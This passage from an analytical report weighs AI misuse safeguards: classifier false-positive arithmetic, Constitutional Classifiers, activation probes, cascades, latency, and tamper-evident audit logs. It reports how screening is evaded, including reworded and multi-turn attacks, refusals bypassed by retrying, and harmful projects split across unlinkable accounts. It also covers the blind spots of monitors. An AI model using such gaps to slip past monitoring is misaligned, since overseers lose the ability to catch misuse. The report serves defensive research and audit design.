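An open-weight model is probably an adequate substitute against a neglected server with a known flaw, but probably not yet against a well-defended one. A filter therefore achieves most by blocking work that only the strongest models can do, and little by blocking tasks like those in the Amazon report, which every model Anthropic tried could at least partly reproduce.

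There are fewer measurements in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. SecureBio reports that leading models have outscored human experts on its tests, so a model a few months behind may have outscored them on some tests too. But answering questions is a smaller part of making a pathogen than of breaking into a computer, and it is harder to say what would count as an adequate substitute in biology.

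Bianco writes that state-backed groups moved to models on their own machines after providers banned them, but names no case. In the best-documented case, a capable group chose a hosted model despite the risk of being caught. Anthropic disclosed this espionage campaign in late 2025, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the operators had used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign of its kind. Open-weight models lagged further behind then, by 6 to 10 months on AISI's measure, so the same group might choose differently now. Providers also see only the attackers who use their services, so hosted models are over-represented among known cases.

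Attackers who switched from Claude to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro would save money, but they would have a less capable model and need some time to set it up. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models in its comparison. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

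This premise is a problem for the critics because defenders can switch too. The engineer with the one-line fix rented GLM-5.3 from a host, and Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself. If switching is easy for everyone, the safety penalty is only the time it takes to switch. The critics' case therefore depends on defenders being less able to switch, which is plausible. Campbell and colleagues expect organisational constraints to keep defenders on safety-trained models, and Bianco says that most security teams lack Hugging Face's expertise. Neither estimates how many teams are in this position.

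### What the safeguards may still gain

AISI answers the displacement argument by arguing that the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders "preparation time". They can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar help without safeguards. Each stronger closed model gives defenders another such period, but the period is short. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so with a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that particular jump in capability.

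Delaying attackers' access to strong models helps defenders only if defenders can use those models in the meantime. The argument from delay therefore supports a narrow filter combined with wide access for vetted defenders, but it gives little support to a filter that interrupts a defender making a one-line repair.

Providers can also learn about attackers who use their hosted models. Anthropic could expose the 2025 campaign because the operators were using its model, whereas an attack run on private hardware leaves the provider nothing to examine. Blocking can remove this benefit, since a filter strict enough to drive attackers away also stops the provider from observing them. Letting them continue under observation would avoid this, at the risk of helping them in the meantime.

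The remaining reply is that providers can widen exemptions. The competition data support attaching exemptions to accounts rather than relying on typed claims of authorisation, which the models treated as suspicious. Wider exemptions would do little to help the engineer who objected to the conditions themselves.

### Measuring the loss on both sides

The safeguards can do more good than harm even if, as critics argue, defenders lose more time to them than attackers do. Suppose a filter delays 10,000 defenders by half an hour each and ten attackers by 40 hours each. Defenders lose 5,000 hours and attackers lose 400. The filter is still worthwhile if an hour of attackers' work does more than 12.5 times as much damage as an hour of defenders' work prevents. That ratio may be easy to exceed in biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but it may not be in routine web security.

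To test whether safeguards slow defenders more than attackers, researchers could give skilled people pairs of tasks, one defensive and one offensive, that need the same techniques. Some participants would use a hosted model with its safeguards on, and others would use the same model with them off. Anyone who was blocked could switch to an open-weight model. Researchers would then measure how much extra time the safeguards added to each task, including retries and switching, because a count of refusals wouldn't show how quickly people recover from them.

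*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) provides partial evidence by recording refusals by AI agents on both an offensive and a defensive benchmark. Its two refusal rates aren't directly comparable, because it counts a refusal on an offensive task only if the attempt failed, but counts any refusal during a defensive task. It also generally ends an attempt at the first refusal it detects, whereas a person would rephrase the request or try another model.

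Companies could provide some of the data on how safeguards affect defenders without waiting for an experiment. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse. If the teams also recorded how long each refusal delayed their work and what they used instead, they would have the figure missing from the Hugging Face disclosure.

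## How accurately, cheaply and quickly misuse can be detected

Blocks, fallbacks, extra checks and monitoring of approved users all start with a classifier's flag. How much these measures harm honest users depends on how many flags are wrong. Misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier will produce mostly false flags.

### Why most flags are false

As an illustration, suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and flags 0.05% of the rest. That gives 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 2% of flags are correct. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, review takes about 425 hours a day, enough work for about 53 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

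Catching every malicious request would add only five true flags, and the share of real flags would still be just under 2%. The false positive rate matters far more:

| Harmless requests flagged | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 0.2% | 522 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 0.005% | 500 | 16% | 6 |

At the middle rate, a provider that blocks every flagged request refuses about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. That may be justified if the malicious request could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if it could help someone deface a website. Fallback leaves the ratio unchanged but makes each mistake less harmful, so it is acceptable for a wider range of subjects.

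Human review of every flag looks impractical at this rate. Each reviewer would read about 96 flags a day and find fewer than two real ones, which would likely cause the approval fatigue that affects people who supervise agents. If a second automated check kept 95% of the true flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 90 true and 50 false flags would remain, few enough for two people to read. This assumes that the two checks don't tend to misclassify the same requests.

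The least certain number in the example is the 100 malicious requests, because providers can count the misuse they catch but can only estimate the rest. If there were 1,000, about 16% of the requests the same classifier flagged would be malicious, instead of 2%.

A classifier with a good headline score can still produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for a related problem, AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when attacks made up 2% of cases. The calculated share of correct alerts fell to 0.4% when one case in 1,000 was an attack.

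False flags also affect some honest users more than others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The Gemini 2.5 Flash model, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about security. If 1% of the 10 million daily requests in the example were security questions, a 14.1% false-flag rate would produce 14,100 false flags a day, almost three times as many as all the other traffic.

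The Google researchers accepted some of this imbalance on purpose. When they set their classifiers' thresholds, they weighted mistakes on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as mistakes on harmless security questions, because they considered occasional errors on security questions tolerable. That is a reasonable choice for a product with a very large general audience, but it also supports security professionals' complaint that they bear most of the errors.

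### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's published research gives the fullest account of what this kind of screening costs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model generate training examples from a constitution, the kind of rulebook used for Fable 5's biology classifier. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One screened the user's prompt, and the other screened the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway.

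"Constitutional Classifiers" describes two versions of a system that guards a model against misuse. To test the first, 405 people were invited to look for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more requests than the second.

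The second version of the classifiers was meant to be practical. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. They increased refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. These modest increases were measured on different classifiers from the ones that faced 3,000 hours of attacks. For a service with 10 million requests a day, a rise of 0.38 points would mean 38,000 more refusals a day.

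### Exchange classifiers and the arithmetic of a cascade

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a much cheaper successor, which they reached in three steps.

The first step was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. Some answers look harmless alone but are plainly dangerous in light of the question, and a classifier given only the answer will miss them. Paid attackers found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in this design as in the older one, but it needed about 50% more computing power because a larger model now had to process every answer.

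The second step was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and a costlier one sees only what the first escalates. The expected cost per request is:

expected cost = C₁ + p × C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the first and second stages, and p is the share of requests that the first stage escalates. In Anthropic's system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the expected cost is 0.333 + 0.100 = 0.433 times C₂, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on every request. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share in the paper.

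Anthropic measured a larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model alone accounted for a factor of three. The cascade and everything else account for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 the formula predicts.

A high false positive rate is tolerable in the first stage of a cascade, because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. But the average escalation rate can be misleading. OpenAI's first stage mainly identifies the subject of a request, so someone who works in biology may have nearly every request escalated while most users have none.

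### Linear probes

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cost, so escalating 5% of requests instead of 10% would cut the total by only about 12%. The third step was therefore to replace the first stage with one that costs almost nothing.

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

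score = σ(w · a + b)

In this formula, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes the total into that range. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

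A single odd token can produce a high probe score, so Anthropic averages scores over neighbouring tokens. Its probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which would be a serious fault in a system that blocked requests based on the probe's score alone. When the probe is only a first stage, these false positives mostly add to the second stage's workload.

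In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. A separate classifier then scores the escalated exchanges, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination worked better than the probe alone, the classifier alone, or two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The second check in the base-rate example had to differ from the first in roughly this way.

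If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 times C₂, which is 7.9 times less than the earlier cascade. Anthropic reports a reduction of about eight times compared with that cascade and about 40 times compared with the exchange classifier.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
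| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the first generation still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the guarded models have changed since, but it suggests that computing cost is no longer a strong reason for a large provider to screen less.

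Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the first-generation system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison implies. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade it replaced. The 0.05% comes from a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later figure for Claude Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, isn't directly comparable, but most of the gap is probably because Anthropic had decided to restrict much more.

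Anthropic's evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At the first-generation rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably more robust than the first generation, but the data can't establish that it is more robust than the two systems in between.

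Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Evading the classifiers can make the model less useful. Of two attacks of the kind that worked against the first-generation classifiers, one cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%.

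### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

Google DeepMind's cascade also starts with a probe but uses two thresholds. The system lets through requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only requests that score in between go to a larger model, so p in the cost formula becomes the share of those requests.

This design runs the compute-heavy check only when the probe is unsure, so the probe's confident errors go uncorrected. Anthropic's version checks every suspicious exchange a second time, which uses more compute but protects honest users better.

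Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sending Flash about 8% of requests, gave fewer errors under their weighting than using either alone. They estimated that this cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request. If all requests cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much, so the escalated requests were probably shorter than average, or the two figures describe different settings. The margins of error are wide enough that the ranking of the designs is uncertain.

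Their results for separate kinds of traffic are more informative than the combined score:

| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Flags a harmless security conversation | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| Misses a short attack request | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack request in a very long prompt | 6.1% | 3.0% |
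| Misses an attack that develops over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Misses an attack that another AI has reworded | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The selected probe works well on long prompts only because it averages its score over short windows of text and uses the highest average. A probe that averages over the whole text missed 99.1% of the attack requests in very long prompts, since a few harmful lines barely change the average of a million tokens. Google could also have trained a probe on long texts, but in its experiments that cost 22 times as much.

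The probe missed over 40% of the reworded attacks, a poor result for a safeguard against determined attackers. The researchers say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless deployed probes in Gemini, where they can cheaply catch people who make less effort.

A more recent probe did better on attacks that unfold over a long task. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built it for a model from their company, Reflection AI, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe carries information forward from earlier tokens, so its score reflects the conversation so far. The researchers labelled individual passages as harmful or harmless, as well as whole conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a much larger model that read the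 text, caught 72.7% at a threshold set the same way.

The team also replayed recorded jailbreaks that had worked on the unmonitored model. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had never faced the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against people trying to evade it.

### The delay that users notice

The provider pays for the computing, but users notice the delay. A cascade's average delay follows the same formula as its cost, but the delay varies widely between requests. Suppose the first stage takes no noticeable time, and the second takes two seconds and checks 5.5% of requests. The average delay is 0.11 seconds, but about 19 requests in 20 have no noticeable delay and the other takes two seconds longer. An agent that made 200 requests in a row would be delayed about 11 times and finish about 22 seconds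 later.

The delay also depends on when the check runs. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three arrangements, using an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 pieces and a check that takes 36 milliseconds:

- One check after the model has finished adds 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until then if the provider holds the answer back.
- A pause for a check after every piece adds 576 milliseconds in total.
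- A check on each piece while the model writes the next one adds 36 milliseconds at the end, provided that the checks keep up.

Some checks can keep up with a model as it writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured several that took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than the models in the test took to write a token. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a commercial filter and about 60 milliseconds at the 90th percentile, not counting network time. The slowest requests can take much longer than the median. For one version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the median was 41 milliseconds, but one request in 100 took at least 326 milliseconds.

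When checks run throughout an answer, the delay grows with the answer's length. With *ADTGuard* (2026), the first token of an answer to a 1,000-token prompt arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104, a difference few people would notice. But a 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, about 12% longer.

Alfano and colleagues measured delay with 64 people using the model at once. When the probe shared the model's four graphics processors, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the provider then pays for 25% more hardware, so output per processor falls by about 20%. Sharing is therefore probably better for most providers.

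In a system with several stages, the wait depends on how far a request gets. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) reports an average of 297 milliseconds with all checks on and 4,008 milliseconds with the first one removed. The full system was faster because all 400 test prompts were harmful and the first check rejected most of them before the model wrote anything. A harmless request has to pass every stage to be answered, so it doesn't get this speedup. One example in the system's log, a question about the capital of France, took 917 milliseconds. In a separate accuracy test, the system blocked 88% of harmful prompts and allowed 89.5% of harmless ones.

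The long waits come from second stages that reason before they decide, as OpenAI's does. A malware analysis study, *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), suggests how much delay such a stage can add. A language model reviewed 31% of cases, and the average decision time rose from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds, or about 21 extra seconds for each reviewed case. The slowest 5% of decisions took almost 23 seconds or more. Accuracy barely changed. A provider's reviewing model may be much faster, but the example shows why an average delay should be reported with the share of requests that wait.

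### A separate outcome for uncertain cases

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI systems connected to chemistry tools. Most classifiers turn a score into a yes or no, but this filter has a third outcome, "review". It assesses the substance and the requested action separately. One part checks the compound against official registers and compares its structure and predicted effects with those of known dangerous compounds. The other sorts requests into four types: describing a substance, protecting people from it, making or altering it, or acquiring it.

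The system reads each request in two wordings and then applies these rules:

1. If both readings find a request for description or protection, the system allows it, even for a dangerous compound.
2. If either reading finds a request to make or acquire a compound that the first part has flagged, the system stops it.
3. If the compound is not flagged but the evidence is incomplete or the readings disagree, the system holds the request for review.
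4. Other requests go ahead.

The researchers tested it on 82 compounds that the US government had put under control after 2016 and on 410 reference compounds:

| Request | Total | Stopped | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make or acquire a controlled compound | 2,624 | 2,464 | 160 | 0 |
| Make or acquire a reference compound | 13,120 | 544 | 2,752 | 9,824 |
| Describe any compound | 7,872 | 45 | 224 | 7,603 |
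| Protect people from any compound | 7,872 | 0 | 0 | 7,872 |

The system stopped 93.9% of the requests to make or acquire controlled compounds and sent the remaining 160 to review, so it allowed none. Without the review outcome, it would have had to either allow those 160 or refuse 2,752 more requests about reference compounds. Separating the action from the substance also worked well, since the system allowed every request for protective advice. The descriptive requests it wrongly restricted came from only two templates, one about filling in an approval form and one about editing a text. Both mentioned acquiring or making a compound without asking for help doing so.

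The system still hindered honest users, stopping or holding 25.1% of requests to make or acquire reference compounds. The review queue also has the same base-rate problem as any other set of flags. Of the 3,136 held requests in the table, only 160, or about 5%, concerned making or acquiring a controlled compound. Such requests made up 8% of this test and would be far rarer in ordinary traffic.

"Review" can also hide a system's inability to decide. In a second test, the system had only historical records and could not confirm whether a compound was legal. It stopped about 5% of requests to make or acquire reference compounds and sent the rest to review. The paper leaves the handling of these cases to whoever deploys the system, so the figures don't include reviewers' time or mistakes.

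The main result also depends partly on looking compounds up, since 59 of the 77 controlled compounds for which the system stopped requests matched an official register. The specialised design still did better than general-purpose filters. When the researchers reworded a smaller set of requests in various ways, Meta's Llama Guard restricted 34.1% of those about harmless compounds and only 26.0% of those about risky ones.

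### What happens when requests change

A classifier trained on past examples can miss new kinds of misuse. In the chemical screening, Shao and colleagues gave the system only the records of compounds the government had controlled earlier, then tested it on those controlled later. A simple version based on structure and physical properties flagged 57 of 58 compounds whose core structure was already on record, but only 33 of 49 with a new core structure.

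In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined the same problem in safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models is least likely to give a harmful answer. Their router's predictions had an AUROC of 0.856 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, but 0.651 when the categories were new (0.5 is chance). Testing a router on the categories it was trained on can therefore make it look much better than it would be against a new kind of misuse.

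The paper's main subject is a mistake that works in the other direction. Researchers usually judge a router against the best single model, but one major benchmark chooses that model by looking at the test results, which nobody can do in advance. With two models to choose from and new categories of request, the average results were:

| Choice of model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen with hindsight | 18.7% |
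| Best single model, chosen from training data | 23.0% |
| Router | 22.3% |

The router seems to perform worse than the choice made in hindsight but slightly better than the choice a company could actually have made. Across pools of two to 44 models, choosing in hindsight added 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with familiar categories and 4.5 to 11.3 points with new ones. The effect met the researchers' preset standard in only three of seven collections of safety tests.

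Even the fairer comparison shows little benefit from routers. In 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the number of models, the router sent every new request to the same model, the one a company would have picked from the training data anyway. On one set of agent tasks, a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points.

These numbers don't measure how well fallback works, because fallback is a different kind of routing that starts from one strong model and diverts only flagged requests. But they do affect how to interpret a provider's claims. For example, the 99% block rate of Anthropic's June classifier is for a familiar attack and is weak evidence of how well it would block a new one. A more demanding test would be to leave a whole category of misuse out of the training data and measure how much of it the classifier catches.

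The Reflection AI probe was tested on unfamiliar material. With the thresholds unchanged, it caught 78.7% of harmful requests in a set of isolated questions, down from 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent tasks. It flagged 5.73% of the harmless security questions in the same set but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so its false positive rate can vary tenfold between two groups of honest users.

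### Misuse spread over many requests

The classifiers discussed so far all look for harm within a single exchange or conversation. But someone can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors detect this, and how well they detect harmful instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It compares 17 monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts, allowing each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless ones.

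More context helped monitors detect harmful requests that were divided into parts. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful transcripts, while one given the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%. But the second monitor often flagged a transcript before the agent had done anything harmful. Its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal in only 16.6% of the harmful transcripts, compared with 49.5% for the best monitor.

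A provider that acts on early flags interrupts people over preparation that might never lead to harm. In a test on transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as the harmful step came up, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts on most models. The main model's refusal had already prevented the harm, so the flag would only add a mark against the account.

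The instructions given to a monitor mattered as much as its access to the conversation. The monitor that caught 95.6% of divided requests had been told to judge what the user seemed to want. It did little better than guessing on hidden instructions, where the user is innocent, with an AUROC of 0.52. Telling it to judge the agent's actions instead raised the AUROC to 0.985 and hardly changed its results on divided requests.

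A 10% limit on false positives suits a research comparison but not a public service. If the 10 million requests in the base-rate example formed a million conversations, a monitor at that limit would flag up to 100,000 harmless ones a day. The benchmark doesn't show how much of this misuse a monitor could catch at the lower false-positive rates that providers need. Transcripts written by a single AI model may also be easier to judge than real conversations.

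Dividing the work between accounts makes detection harder still. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that this kind of monitoring is limited by how much of the activity the monitor has access to. If two accounts each do half of a project, both may look harmless, and a provider that deletes their requests after answering can't compare them later.

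## What a record must contain for a decision to be checked later

An engineer whose request was blocked, a regulator, or the provider's own staff after an attack may want to know whether a particular decision was right. An estimate of how often the classifier makes mistakes isn't enough to tell them. Weeks may have passed by then, and they can check only what the provider recorded at the time.

An auditor would start with four questions:

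- Did the provider apply its rule as written?
- Did it treat like cases alike?
- Who overrode a decision, and why?
- Is anything missing from the log?

### From the questions to the fields

To check whether the provider followed its rule, the auditor needs the request class, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the classifier and the policy. The versions matter because providers change classifiers without renaming the model, as Anthropic did twice with Fable 5 in summer 2026. The rule also covers what happens after the classifier flags a request, so the auditor needs the path the request took and the name of the model that answered.

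An auditor finds similar cases to compare mainly by request class and score. A pseudonymous account code links requests from the same customer, while the provider keeps the customer's name elsewhere. Suppose the log holds 1,000 exploit-development requests that scored between 0.70 and 0.80, when the threshold was 0.70. If 990 went to fallback and ten got a normal answer, each of the ten should have an exemption or a reviewer's decision attached, because a normal answer without either is a mistake or a favour to the customer.

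This comparison doesn't work if the provider logs only flagged requests, because the log leaves out every request the classifier let through. Logging a short entry for each request would solve this. At 300 bytes an entry, 10 million requests a day would take up 3 gigabytes a day, or about 1.1 terabytes a year, which is very little storage for a large provider.

When a reviewer overrides a decision, the auditor needs the previous decision, the time and reason for the override, and a code that identifies the reviewer. The record should also show what notice the user got and, if the whole account was limited, list the earlier flags.

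### A record for the security engineer

Suppose the engineer's request for a working exploit test goes to a provider that uses fallback, and the engineer appeals. The entries below are invented. The provider could keep all of them without keeping the text of the request, as long as the written reasons don't quote it. The last column lists what an auditor couldn't check without that text.

| Field | Entry | What nobody can check without the text |
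|---|---|---|
| Time | October 14, 2026, 09:42 UTC | Nothing |
| Account | A7F3, a pseudonym | Nothing |
| Request class | Exploit development | Whether the request belonged in this class |
| Classifier and policy version | Classifier 4.2; policy of September 1 | Whether this version handles the request as intended |
| Score and threshold | 0.83; 0.70 | Whether the classifier really gave this score |
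| Path taken | Fallback | Nothing |
| Model that answered | The weaker model, with its version | Whether the answer was safe or useful |
| Notice given | Notice of the switch, 09:42 | Nothing |
| Appeal | Filed October 15 | Whether the engineer described the request accurately |
| Reviewer and reason | R12: "own test server, permission confirmed" | Whether the reason fits the request |
| Outcome | Appeal upheld October 19; exemption granted | Whether the outcome was right |

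Without the text of the request, an auditor can establish that the provider followed its procedure, but not whether the flag was wrong, which is the central complaint. For example, the auditor can confirm that a score of 0.83 was above the threshold, that the request was routed according to the policy, and that someone answered the appeal in four days. The auditor can also look for odd patterns, such as a reviewer who upholds far more appeals than colleagues do.

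To rerun the classifier, an auditor would need the whole input, not just the sentence the engineer typed, because Fable 5's classifiers also process files, search results and stored memory. The auditor would also need a working copy of the classifier, which the provider may since have retired.

The provider can keep a hash of the text as a partial substitute. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same value, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value. If the engineer's company kept the request, it could give the text to an auditor, who would hash it and compare the result with the record. A match would prove that the provider had screened this text. The hash is of little use if nobody kept the text.

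### A draft format for refusals

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a common format for such records to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard. An episode in January 2026 prompted it. By the draft's account, the AI system Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. Outsiders could not check how often Grok had refused.

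The draft is strongest on missing entries. The AI system has to log each attempt before any safety evaluation begins, so that it can't record only the requests that turned out well. It then logs exactly one outcome, which gives a simple test:

attempts = refusals + answers + errors

Suppose a day's log contains 10,000 attempts, 9,930 answers, 60 refusals and eight errors. Two attempts have no outcome. They may still be in progress, or someone may have removed their outcome entries. The auditor has to pair each attempt with its outcome rather than just compare totals, because an attempt with two outcomes can cancel out an attempt with none.

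Kamimura covers the other three questions less well. It makes the policy, the model, the risk score and the reason for refusal optional, and leaves thresholds, classifier versions and appeals to any extra fields a developer adds. It records human involvement only as yes or no, without a reviewer or reason. Fallback is also awkward to record, because if one model refuses and another answers, the attempt has two outcomes unless the second model's turn counts as a new attempt.

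The draft requires a hash of each prompt and forbids storing the prompt itself. This protects privacy only partly, because someone with access to the log could hash a long list of likely prompts and look for matches. Kamimura suggests access controls, rate limits and limited retention. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would be a stronger defence.

### Hash chains

A decision record is weak evidence if its keeper can quietly edit it. In a tamper-evident log, anyone holding an earlier summary of the log can detect a later change. The simplest version is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

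h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with record i. As a toy example, let H(a, b) be the last two digits of 7a + 3b, start the chain at 0, and let each record contain only a classifier score out of 100. The engineer's request is record 2, with a score of 83. Later, someone changes the score to 63 so that the request appears to have been below the threshold of 70.

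| Record | Original score | Original hash | Score after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 54 | 18 | 54 |
| 2 | 83 | 27 | 63 | 67 |
| 3 | 52 | 45 | 52 | 25 |
| 4 | 94 | 97 | 94 | 57 |

The original hash of record 2, for instance, is 27, the last two digits of 7 × 54 + 3 × 83 = 627. The change alters every hash from record 2 onwards, so an auditor who noted last week that the final hash was 97 would notice that it is now 57. A forger could easily find another score that gives the original hash here, because there are only 100 possible values, but could not feasibly do so with a real hash function.

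*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a chain like this with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate the entry, hashes the key to get the next one, and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't recover the previous keys to forge earlier entries. A trusted machine elsewhere stores the first key, so it can recompute all the others and check the log.

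### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check. To confirm that one old record belongs to a log of a million, an auditor may have to recompute hundreds of thousands of hashes. In a Merkle tree, the log instead hashes each record separately and then combines the hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, remains. With the same four records and the same toy function (a single record is paired with 0):

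1. The scores 18, 83, 52 and 94 give the hashes 54, 49, 56 and 82.
2. The pair 54 and 49 gives 25, and the pair 56 and 82 gives 38.
3. The pair 25 and 38 gives the root, 89.

To prove that the engineer's record is in the log, the provider supplies the record and two other hashes, 54 and 38. The auditor computes 49 from the score of 83, then 25 from 54 and 49, then 89 from 25 and 38, which matches the root. If the provider had changed the score to 63, the same steps would give 29. The auditor never sees the other three records, so the engineer's company could check its own entry without learning anything about other customers.

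Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million records is about 20 doublings, so proving that a record is among them takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach compared a classic hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. The chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while the tree needed 3 kilobytes.

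The tree also gives a quick way to prove that nobody has changed earlier records. When the example log held only two records, its root was 25. An auditor who saved that number needs only the hash 38 to compute today's root of 89, which shows that the first two records are unchanged. For a log of a million records, such a proof takes at most 21 hashes.

Certificate Transparency, a system for logging website security certificates, relies on both kinds of proof. Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified the first version in 2013, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revised it. A certificate is evidence of a website's identity, but an authority can issue one to the wrong person. Public logs let site owners look for certificates they never requested. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

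### What the hashes do not prove

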